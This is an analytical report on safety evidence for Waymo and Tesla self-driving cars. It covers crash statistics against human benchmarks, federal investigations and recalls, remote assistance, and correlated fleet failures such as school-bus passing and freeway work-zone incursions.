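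This comparison is rough, because Waymo seems to have recalculated parts of the benchmark between releases. The expected number of serious crashes in Phoenix was about 9.5 in both March and June 2026, even though Waymo drove another 11.6 million miles there. Also, a street that is safe for people can confuse software, as an airport kerb may. But the crash data provide little evidence that harder streets are hiding rapid progress.

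### Crashes that better software may not prevent

More plausibly, other people's mistakes cause most of the remaining crashes. Waymo has nearly eliminated some kinds of crash but has had much less effect on others.

| Type of injury crash, to June 2026 | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
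| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper from Waymo covering 56.7 million miles, had already found that Waymo's rate of injury crashes at intersections was 96% lower than that of human drivers (confidence interval 87% to 99%). It found no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse.

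Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them the Waymo is probably the car in front. Waymo's summary doesn't separate the two roles, but in the IIHS study's two-vehicle cases, another vehicle hit the back of a Waymo 13 times and a Waymo hit the vehicle ahead twice. Waymo's rate of hitting the car ahead was 91% below the human rate, while its rate of being hit from behind was only 40% below, and the interval for that second figure just includes no difference.

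If Waymo prevented every crash except front-to-rear and secondary ones, and those continued at their current rate, its injury rate would be 89% below the human benchmark. So to get from the current 82% to much beyond 90% on streets full of human drivers, Waymo would have to stop other people from running into its cars.

Waymo has some control over how often its cars are hit from behind, because a car that brakes for no reason is more likely to be hit. Across all the companies in the IIHS study, the self-driving car was the striking vehicle in 6% of front-to-rear crashes but probably the main contributor in 13%, so in some cases it seems to have led the other driver to hit it. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if its car helped cause them.

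If other drivers put a firm lower limit on Waymo's crash rate, front-to-rear crashes should hold steady while other types become rarer. Since September 2025, front-to-rear injury crashes have fallen by 12% per mile and all other injury crashes by 21%, but neither change is distinguishable from chance, so there is too little data to tell whether such a limit exists. Other people also cause most crashes of the other types. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of its 64 crashes.

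The total is therefore a poor measure of whether Waymo's software is improving. If the software is responsible for about a sixth of crashes, halving its errors would lower the total by only 8%, too little to see in these numbers. We would observe a flat 82% whether the software had stopped improving or had halved its errors.

A more telling measure is miles per crash in which the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor. Under the IIHS coding, there were ten such crashes in 50 million miles, or one per 5 million miles, with an interval from 2.7 million to 10.4 million. Applying the same coding to crashes in the 221 million miles since then would be a much better test of progress. We would expect about 44 such crashes if the rate had stayed the same and about 22 if Waymo had halved it.

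### How far the record reaches

Another objection, which Quartz (2026) attributes to analysts, is that Waymo's taxis keep to urban roads the company has already mapped. This doesn't undermine the comparison with human drivers on those roads, but it limits where we can apply the result, because human risk varies greatly from place to place. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston. Waymo's five areas also get almost no snow.

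Atlanta is the best available test of whether Waymo's safety record carries over to a new city. In 8.6 million miles there, Waymo had seven injury crashes against about 55 expected, an 87% reduction. It had no serious-injury crashes, but with only about two expected, a fleet no better than human drivers would have a 15% chance of the same result. These results show that Waymo can move to another warm American city without losing its advantage in ordinary injury crashes, but they are not much evidence of how it would perform in a Denver winter.

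### Deaths

At least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. The speeding driver was at fault. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, died after he ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian and was then hit by a second car, which drove off. The Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in that crash either. Both crashes meet Waymo's definition of a serious crash, so they should be among the three it has recorded.

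These deaths don't suggest that the software is dangerous. But they mean Waymo can't use the easiest statistical proof of safety, which Kalra and Paddock put at 275 million miles without a death, even though it has now driven about that far.

A direct comparison of fatal crash rates is still inconclusive. In the IIHS data, human drivers on surface streets in Waymo's cities were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271 million. If Waymo has been in only two, a fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to report a separate fatality comparison. It points instead to a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when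 it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but reconstructed crashes include only the dangers that people created, not any new ones that the software might create.

CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) describes Jonathan Slotkin's argument in The New York Times that Waymo's results resemble a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment plainly works. CleanTechnica itself thinks billions of miles are needed to establish the trend. Slotkin's argument is stronger for injuries, where a few hundred million miles have already settled the direction of the result, but it is reasonable to wait for more evidence on deaths.

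If Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes is half the local human rate, then by Kalra and Paddock's formula it would need about 560 million miles, rather than billions, for a good chance of proving that its rate is lower. At the 4 million miles a week Waymo was driving in June 2026, it would reach that total in late 2027.

Before then, a single crash could matter more than the average crash rate. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise taxi dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues note that those two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both programmes. Federal investigators are now examining a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

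## Evidence from Tesla's crash records

Tesla's crash data cover three kinds of driving: Robotaxis with nobody supervising, Robotaxis with a safety monitor aboard, and customers' cars running FSD (Supervised). Only the first is directly comparable with Waymo's record. Many claims about Tesla's safety, both favorable and unfavorable, come from comparing one of these records with a human benchmark that counts something different.

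### What Tesla has to report

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a company to report a crash if its system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash was severe enough. The severity threshold depends on the level of automation. A crash with a Level 2 system counts if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For Level 3 and above, a tow or enough property damage also counts. Tesla may therefore have to report a Robotaxi crash that it would not have to report if the same damage happened to an owner's car.

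Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields in a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the narrative. Tesla redacted the narrative of every Robotaxi crash until May 2026. In 2025, Electrek concluded from the remaining fields that one Robotaxi had driven into a car that was backing up, and that two other crashes involved a cyclist and an unknown animal.

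*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces the narratives Tesla later released, which describe what are almost certainly the same three crashes. A driver reversing the wrong way in a parking lot hit a Tesla, a pedicab clipped the mirror of a Tesla waiting at a red light, and a dog ran into the road. Tesla's secrecy made the company look worse in these cases, but it also hid two crashes in which remote operators were driving (Engadget, *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*).

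### Robotaxi crashes with a monitor aboard

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) gives the fullest count, with 43 Robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026. Motorhead is a newsletter by Brad Munchen, a critic of Tesla.

| | With a safety monitor | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 19 | 24 |
| Crashes with an injury | 2 | 1 |
| Injury crashes involving hospital treatment | 1 | 1 |
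| Known mileage | About 800,000 paid miles by mid-January 2026 | Nearly 2 million miles by the end of September 2026 |

Alvarez's list covers 17 of the monitored crashes. In eight, another road user ran into the Tesla, which was standing still in six of them. In two, remote operators were driving the Tesla. In the other seven, the software was driving, and the car hit a dog, a kerb (twice), a pole, a chain, a trailer hitch and a parked tow truck. The fastest of the 17 was the collision with the dog, at 27 mph. The software seems to have had trouble judging small gaps, a weakness that mostly causes cosmetic damage.

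These mild crashes led to some alarming headlines. Fortune (2026) reported Electrek's estimate that Robotaxis were crashing once every 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in 800,000 paid miles. Eight days later, another Fortune (2026) article compared this rate with two benchmarks for human drivers. It was four times Tesla's own figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and more than eight times the other benchmark of one crash every 500,000 miles.

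The second comparison is unfair. Templeton's similar figure of 500,000 miles is for crashes that involve the police, and drivers rarely call the police after touching a kerb at 2 mph. Tesla's mileage may also be too low. At least seven of the 14 crashes happened with no passenger aboard, so if "paid miles" exclude driving without passengers, the estimate includes those crashes but not the miles driven on those trips. On the other hand, the monitors may have prevented other crashes. We can't tell from these 14 crashes whether the software alone was better or worse than a human driver.

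### Driverless crashes

The first driverless Tesla crashes that Motorhead reports happened in May 2026, four months after Tesla's first rides without safety monitors. Motorhead counts three crashes a month from May through July, then nine in August and six in September, which it calls a surge.

Tesla was adding cities and cars during those months, so the count would have risen even if the cars' safety hadn't changed. If half of the miles from May to September were driven in the last two months, a constant crash rate would put 15 or more of the 24 crashes in those two months about 15% of the time. Tesla doesn't publish monthly mileage, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate rose.

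Tesla's supporters have read too much into the data too. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) describes two crashes between mid-June and mid-July, both with the Tesla stationary. But a fleet that causes an average of one or two crashes a month would still cause none in 14% to 37% of months.

It is also unclear whether driverless Teslas have had one injury crash or two. One driverless Model Y drove over a pothole near a work zone in Dallas at 29 mph, and a rider later said they had sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. A possible second case appears in Loynds (2026), *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, which counts four driverless Cybercab crashes and four with a human supervisor, and mentions a minor injury involving a hospital after a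 5 mph crash in Austin. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* instead places both Cybercab injury crashes in high-speed tests with a driver aboard.

### Crashes with a remote operator driving

Remote operators were driving in five of the 43 crashes, three of them since Tesla began running cars without monitors. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes two from August. In Dallas, a car was wedged between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and the operator trying to free it touched the SUV at 0.4 mph. In Austin, another operator hit a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph.

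The database contains only crashes. Lambert stresses that every remote takeover in it ended in a collision, but that would be true however well the operators drive. If they had taken over 10,000 times without incident, none of those takeovers would be in the database.

The five crashes show that people sometimes drive these cars remotely, so some of Tesla's "unsupervised" miles are remote driving. In four of the crashes, according to Motorhead, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself. Tesla nevertheless reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five. Motorhead found no crash with a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. If Tesla's operators only move stuck cars a few yards, the effect on its mileage is trivial, but nobody can check this unless Tesla publishes the number and length of these takeovers.

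### What two million miles can settle

In October 2026, Tesla said its cars had driven a total of nearly 2 million miles unsupervised, Lambert reports. That is less than 1% of Waymo's total in June. The table shows how many crashes to expect over 2 million miles at Waymo's crash rates and at the rates Waymo estimates for human drivers in the cities where it operates.

| Kind of crash | Expected of human drivers | Expected at Waymo's rate | Chance of none at the human rate |
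|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.4 | 0.02 | 65% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 3.2 | 0.6 | 4% |
| Any reported injury | 7.5 | 1.3 | 0.06% |

Tesla has driven far too few miles to draw any conclusions about serious injuries. A fleet no safer than human drivers would probably have had none over the same distance, and Tesla would need about 14 million miles without one to show that its rate was lower than theirs. Tesla's 2 million miles are just enough to be useful for assessing airbag crashes, but only if there have been none.

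Tesla's record looks best on injuries. A fleet with the human rate of injury crashes would have two or fewer only 2% of the time, and one or none 0.5% of the time. This is decent evidence that driverless Teslas injure people less often than human drivers would on Waymo's streets.

But Tesla doesn't drive on the same streets as Waymo, and human drivers would probably also have fewer crashes on the slow routes in Tesla's small zones. With so few miles, the choice of benchmark matters a great deal. The IIHS's human rate is 1.49 known injury crashes per million miles, which is much lower than Waymo's benchmark. At that rate, human drivers would have only about three such crashes in 2 million miles, and a fleet that merely matched them would have two or fewer 42% of the time.

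We also can't tell whether Tesla has caught up with Waymo. At Waymo's rate, Tesla would have had one or two injury crashes, but even if Tesla's correct count is one, its true rate could be four times Waymo's. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, if the two rates were equal, Tesla would need to drive about 9 million miles to have a good chance of showing that its rate was less than double Waymo's.

Comparing crashes of all kinds requires deciding which of Tesla's 24 a reasonable person would report to the police, as the IIHS researchers did for Waymo. At their benchmark of 4.06 reportable crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about eight in 2 million miles. Tesla's rate would match that if a third of its crashes qualify, and would be three times as high if all of them do. The researchers judged only about a fifth of the crashes they examined to be reportable. The same share would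 give Tesla about five, or 2.6 per million miles, which is lower than the human rate but twice Waymo's. The true share for Tesla may be higher, because companies had to report even more trivial contacts in the years the researchers studied.

### Tesla's safety report for owners' cars

Tesla's customers drive far more miles than its taxis do. FSD (Supervised) passed 14 billion cumulative miles in August 2026, and Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles. According to Motorhead, the company currently claims nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers have.

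Tesla makes two comparisons, one with the average American driver and one with people driving Teslas manually. For the American average, Tesla divides the miles driven by all vehicles by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. It has no matching national data for highways and other roads separately, so it splits the average in the proportions it sees among manually driven Teslas. It also estimates the national rate of minor collisions from the ratio of minor to major collisions among Tesla drivers. If the 229,000 miles that Fortune used is this national estimate, it is partly based on Tesla drivers' collisions.

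Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticize this method in a letter that draws on a Reuters investigation (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They object that Tesla counts its own crashes when an airbag deploys but counts other people's when a car needs a tow, which happens in many milder crashes. This inflates the human crash rate. Tesla could have used federal data on airbag crashes instead.

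They also object that Teslas are newer than the average American car. This is fair, but the effect is probably modest. Swiss Re's results for Waymo imply that recent human-driven cars had very roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than human-driven cars overall, much too small a difference to explain a ninefold gap.

Tesla's better argument is its comparison with manually driven Teslas that have modern safety features. Tesla calls this "the most direct and statistically valid comparison", because the same equipment records both groups' crashes. The comparison largely answers the objections about vehicle age and crash definition. It also makes missing data less of a problem. The senators note that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would report it, but such crashes would be missing from both groups.

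Road mix still distorts the comparison to a limited extent. In 2025, highways made up 63% of FSD miles and 46% of manual miles. If crashes were three times as common per mile off the highway, and FSD made no difference on either kind of road, FSD's overall crash rate would still be 16% lower than the manual rate, or 22% lower if crashes were five times as common. Tesla also reports highway and other driving separately, which removes this distortion but doesn't account for differences within each group, such as FSD's rarer use on small local streets.

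A more serious problem is that when owners switch FSD off before a difficult stretch, some of the riskiest driving is recorded as manual. Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if FSD was on at impact or in the five seconds before. If an owner takes over while FSD is driving into danger and crashes eight seconds later, the crash counts as manual. NHTSA's 30-second window would include that crash, but it also includes crashes that were entirely the human's fault.

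Tesla could largely correct for drivers' choices about using FSD with data it already has. It could take the cars that had the free trial of FSD in late 2025 and compare all their crashes during the trial, whether FSD or a person was driving, with all crashes in similar cars that weren't offered it. Switching FSD off in difficult moments would then no longer make it look safer.

### A record of two drivers

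Even a perfect comparison would measure the owner and the software together. Suppose the software alone would cause a major crash every 50,000 miles, and attentive owners prevent 99 of every 100. Together they would crash once every 5 million miles, close to Tesla's figure. The rate would be the same if the software alone crashed every 500,000 miles and complacent owners prevented only 90 of every 100. Without supervision, the first system would crash ten times as often as the second.

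Tesla's published rate is therefore evidence that supervised FSD may be a safe way for its customers to travel, but it doesn't measure how safe FSD would be without their supervision.

A change in the combined rate is just as hard to interpret. Motorhead reports that, in the first nine months of 2026, airbag crashes in Teslas using driver assistance rose by 186% from a year earlier on city and other non-highway roads, to 414, and by 160% on highways, to 536. It attributes the worsening partly to the rise in city driving's share of FSD miles from 36% to 42%, but that cannot explain the increase on highways. Given the change in road mix, total miles would have had to grow about 2.5-fold to keep the city crash rate constant and about 2.9-fold to keep the highway rate constant. Motorhead says crashes grew faster than miles. If so, the software may have become worse, the free trial may have brought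 in drivers with less practice at supervising it, or owners may have become less attentive because the software was better.

The federal reports show that driver supervision sometimes fails to prevent fatal crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in cars reported to be using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler driver assistance. Electrek has matched redacted reports to crashes that the public knew only as ordinary accidents. In one, a 23-year-old died in Clute, Texas, after his car left the road. The police suggested a medical episode, while Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged at 104 mph. Neither account establishes that the software caused the crash.

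### The federal investigations

NHTSA has two open defect investigations into FSD. The more advanced one, on reduced visibility, opened in October 2024 after four crashes. By July 2026 it covered nine crashes, one fatal, and about 3.2 million cars. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's, says the investigation had reached engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. In these crashes, sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras' view. NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August to answer 24 requests, including one for material related to an internal document whose title translates as "Radar Saves Us". Tesla removed the front radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021.

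The other investigation concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. It began in October 2025 as a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million cars, with 58 reports that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Xinhua story on 新浪汽车. In six of the reports, a Tesla entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle. NHTSA is also examining how FSD behaves at railway crossings.

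Nine or 14 crashes among millions of cars can't establish a failure rate, but they are useful for identifying faults that an average can hide. The glare cases matter particularly for unsupervised driving because a taxi company can keep its cars off the road in fog, but low sun occurs on most clear days.

A recall would not necessarily take any cars off the road. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars over FSD's behaviour at intersections and fixed them with a software update. NHTSA is separately examining Tesla's certification that the Cybercab, which has no manual controls, meets federal equipment standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). That inquiry, opened on 3 September 2026, the day the car entered service, does not assess how well the car drives.

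### The argument over disclosure

Tesla accepts that its American average rests on imperfect data and might be too high or too low, but it calls FSD's safety benefit "clear and undeniable". It says its redactions protect confidential business information. This is somewhat persuasive for the software version, which could help rivals follow the software's development. It is less persuasive for crash narratives, since a rival would probably learn little from an account of a car hitting a chain. Tesla has now published the narratives for its taxis' crashes, but it still withholds those for many owners' crashes. For example, Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-10653* records a highway crash at 69 mph in Las Vegas in April 2025 without explaining what happened.

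Markey and Blumenthal want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, fleet size, road type, crash severity and the method behind any safety claims they make publicly. They also want companies to report traffic violations and other incidents that don't end in a crash. According to their letter, NHTSA says the Standing General Order is an early-warning system for defects and was never meant to rank companies. That is a reasonable description of the order, but it means Tesla can publish comparisons that NHTSA lacks the data to check.

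## Evidence from failures that are not crashes

A self-driving taxi can go millions of miles without hurting anyone and still be unreliable. It may stop dead in traffic, drive past a school bus, block an ambulance, or sit in an alley until somebody comes to move it. These failures rarely show up in crash records because they usually involve no collision, and there is no national count of them per mile. California changed its rules in April 2026 to collect more data on how driverless fleets operate (California State Assembly, 2026), but for now the evidence is mostly individual cases.

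### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo in Atlanta drove around a bus, close to children who were getting off. By then, Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles, and the agency thought they had probably done this before.

The main cause was a software update. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the update, dated 20 August, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and start moving again. Waymo found the fault in October, corrected all 3,067 cars between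 5 and 17 November, and then filed a recall. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Zhao and colleagues had warned that a long run of improvement can hide a bad release, as happened here in a fleet with an excellent injury record.

The incidents continued. Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras, had documented 19 by late November. At that point an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at pickup and drop-off times (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined because it thought its fixes were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). By late January the district's count had risen to 23 (Education Week, 2026), a slower pace than in the autumn, even allowing for the school holidays.

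At least one of the later cases had a different cause. The federal accident investigator NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

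In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, according to *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says a majority of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025. The rate per mile could still have either fallen or risen, because Waymo drove roughly seven times as many miles in the year after the fix as in the two months when the faulty release was in wide use. The rate fell by about 70% if two thirds of the incidents came after the fix, but rose if nine tenths did.

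### Freeway work zones and flooded roads

Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into freeway work zones. On 19 April 2026, five cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software either failed to recognise the work zone or prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the software to recognise work zones better and slow down in them, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

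Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more did on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The next day, a Waymo drove onto the shoulder to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's freeway ban took effect on 11 November and will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo has since recalled all 4,488 of its cars, and its remedy so far is to keep them off freeways. It reports no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents.

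Waymo dealt with floods in a similar way. On faster roads, its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA noted that by 20 April 2026, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, while the permanent remedy was still in development. Restricting when and where the cars drive protects passengers immediately, but it doesn't show that the software can handle a flood.

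### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks, and Waymos stopped and blocked traffic. The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports Waymo's statement that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests slowed the replies and added to the congestion.

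Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure. He is right about the backlog, but it formed because the cars needed help from remote staff. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that remote staff may struggle to clear such a jam if the system treats every car as independent.

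Within days of the power failure, Waymo announced a software update for its whole fleet, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). It would take another large outage to test the update properly.

### Ambulances and police

In March 2026, a Waymo in Austin spent two minutes blocking an ambulance headed to a shooting that killed three people and injured at least 14, according to the Wired article *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. In late May, another Waymo partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building in Dallas, according to local media reports cited in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

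On 8 July, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, demanded that developers fix how their cars behave around emergencies, and he wanted to hear solutions by the end of the month. His letter, quoted in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, describes cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) describes Waymo as his real target and notes that he had not opened a formal investigation. Texas introduced rules requiring robotaxi companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

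Morrison wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", which is clearly true for a fleet. If a person who drives 12,000 miles a year comes across three emergency scenes in that time, Waymo's fleet would come across about 140 a day at 4 million miles a week.

The problem was still there in November. Alongside the freeway recall, Waymo filed another because its cars did not stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand.

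### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and left her with minor injuries. The crash counts in the usual statistics, but the argument about it is over how a good driver behaves before any hazard appears, which those statistics don't measure.

The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during the morning drop-off. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened its investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), five days after the collision. The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

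Even if Waymo is right about the braking, its car may have been going too fast. Waymo's comparison appears to assume a human driver would have been going the same speed, but a careful driver who saw double-parked cars outside a school might already have slowed down. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing slightly would have been enough. By Waymo's figures, a car that braked equally hard from the same point at 15 mph would have stopped just short of her.

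### Tesla's shorter list

Tesla's taxis have fewer documented cases of this kind. In August 2026, a Robotaxi surrounded by bollards in Austin pushed its way out (CarScoops, *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards*, 2026). Riders of Tesla, Waymo and Zoox taxis have all complained of sudden stops and wrong turns, according to Hively's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026). The best-documented Tesla failures, at red lights and railway crossings, mostly happened in owners' cars, with someone in the driver's seat.

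This shorter list is weak evidence about Tesla's software because its unsupervised taxis have driven so few miles. Waymo received 12 school-bus citations over roughly 28 million miles, or about one per 2.3 million miles. If Tesla's software had the same fault, we would expect about one citation in its nearly 2 million unsupervised miles, with a 40% chance of none.

### What remote staff can do

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistance. The published file of replies includes letters from Waymo and Tesla, and opens with one from Aurora, a driverless truck company (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

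| | Waymo, February 2026 | Tesla, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual help | Answers questions and suggests paths, which the software can reject | Gives advice, changes the car's path, nudges it a short way forwards or backwards |
| Driving from a desk | None. A tool can move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but staff had used it only in training | A last resort. Staff can take over at 2 mph or less and drive at up to 10 mph |
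| Staff on duty | About 70, for more than 3,000 cars | No figure given |
| Location | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Frequency of requests | Withheld as confidential | No figure given |

By SAE International's definitions, Tesla sometimes uses remote driving and Waymo does not, but the difference matters less than Waymo implies. Waymo stressed in its letter that its agents only advise and that the software stays in control. But five weeks before Waymo sent the letter, the software accepted an agent's wrong answer, which it could have rejected, and drove a stopped car past a school bus.

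The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) concluded that the use of remote staff raises questions about how autonomous these cars are. Waymo's taxis still count as unsupervised, since its agents wait for requests instead of watching the road. The office also found that standards vary widely between companies, and Markey asked NHTSA to investigate.

### Cars per worker

The number of cars that one remote worker can serve helps determine what the service costs, and it is also a rough measure of reliability:

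cars per worker = share of time the worker is busy × time between one car's requests ÷ time per request

If each car needs a minute of help every hour, a worker who is busy half the time can serve 30 cars. If each needs it every ten hours, the same worker can serve 300.

Waymo's figures give about 43 cars per worker. Its cars drive 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles each hour for every worker on duty. If an answer takes a minute and staff are busy half the time, each worker gives 30 answers an hour, or one per 11 miles driven. The distance would be 3 miles if answers took 15 seconds and 57 miles if they took five minutes. Waymo says that interactions typically last seconds, so the shorter distances are more likely. It also says the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers, so the cars send many more requests than workers answer.

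Some requests are only for staff to check whether the cabin is clean, and others come from cars that could have carried on safely without help. So the ratio doesn't mean that Waymo's cars are dangerous every few miles, and it can't be compared with miles per critical disengagement.

The ratio is more useful for following one company over time. If the same 70 people could serve all 4,488 cars in the November recall, the ratio would be 64 cars per person, and each car would need a third less of their time. But Waymo could also reach that ratio with quicker answers or busier staff, so outsiders would also need the number of requests per mile. The ratio also excludes the crews who recover stranded cars.

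### When the whole fleet fails at once

Sharing staff between cars works only if the cars need help at different times. In a hypothetical power cut in a city with 500 robotaxis, each car reaches a dark signal after every two minutes of driving and asks for confirmation at every third one. Together the cars send 83 requests a minute at first, but 35 free workers who take a minute per answer can handle only 35. The queue grows until each car waits about eight minutes for every six minutes of driving. At any moment, nearly 300 of the 500 cars are then standing still, although nothing is wrong with any of them.

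This is correlated failure, in which one cause affects many cars together, and a per-mile average doesn't show it. For example, two fleets might each have 4,000 taxis, with every taxi driving 100 miles a day. In the first fleet, 40 cars stall every day in scattered places. In the second, none stall for 99 days and all 4,000 stall on the hundredth. Both average one stall per 10,000 miles, but the second could block a city's roads. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of robotaxis could stall during an earthquake, flood or fire, when blocked roads would do the most harm.

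Correlation between failures also weakens the statistical case for reliability. If failures come ten cars at a time, then after N miles without a failure, the rule of three only puts the rate of these clusters below 3/N per mile. The rate of individual failures could therefore be as high as 30/N, ten times the limit for independent failures. By the same logic, the seven Waymos that drove through the cones on 18 May are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

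Human errors can be correlated too, as when the other five drivers passed the bus in Austin. But the harm from a software fault grows with the size of the fleet. Waymo's faulty school-bus release led to 12 citations in a fleet of about 3,000 cars. The same fault in 300,000 cars, roughly the scale of the update Musk hopes for, would have led to about 1,200 citations if each car drove as much and the fix took as long. Releasing an update to a few cars first would limit the harm if the fault was common enough to show up in those cars.

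### New roads and old mileage

Waymo's large mileage gave little warning of its freeway problems, such as cars entering closed lanes, because most of it was on city streets. Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas when it stopped them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Expansion can therefore interrupt a trend even while the software is improving. Suppose a company adds a kind of road that makes up 2% of its miles, and its cars fail there 50 times as often as elsewhere. Its overall failure rate roughly doubles, which cancels six months of progress if miles per failure had been doubling every six months. A forecast based on the old roads might still be right about those roads, but it would give too early a date for the larger service.

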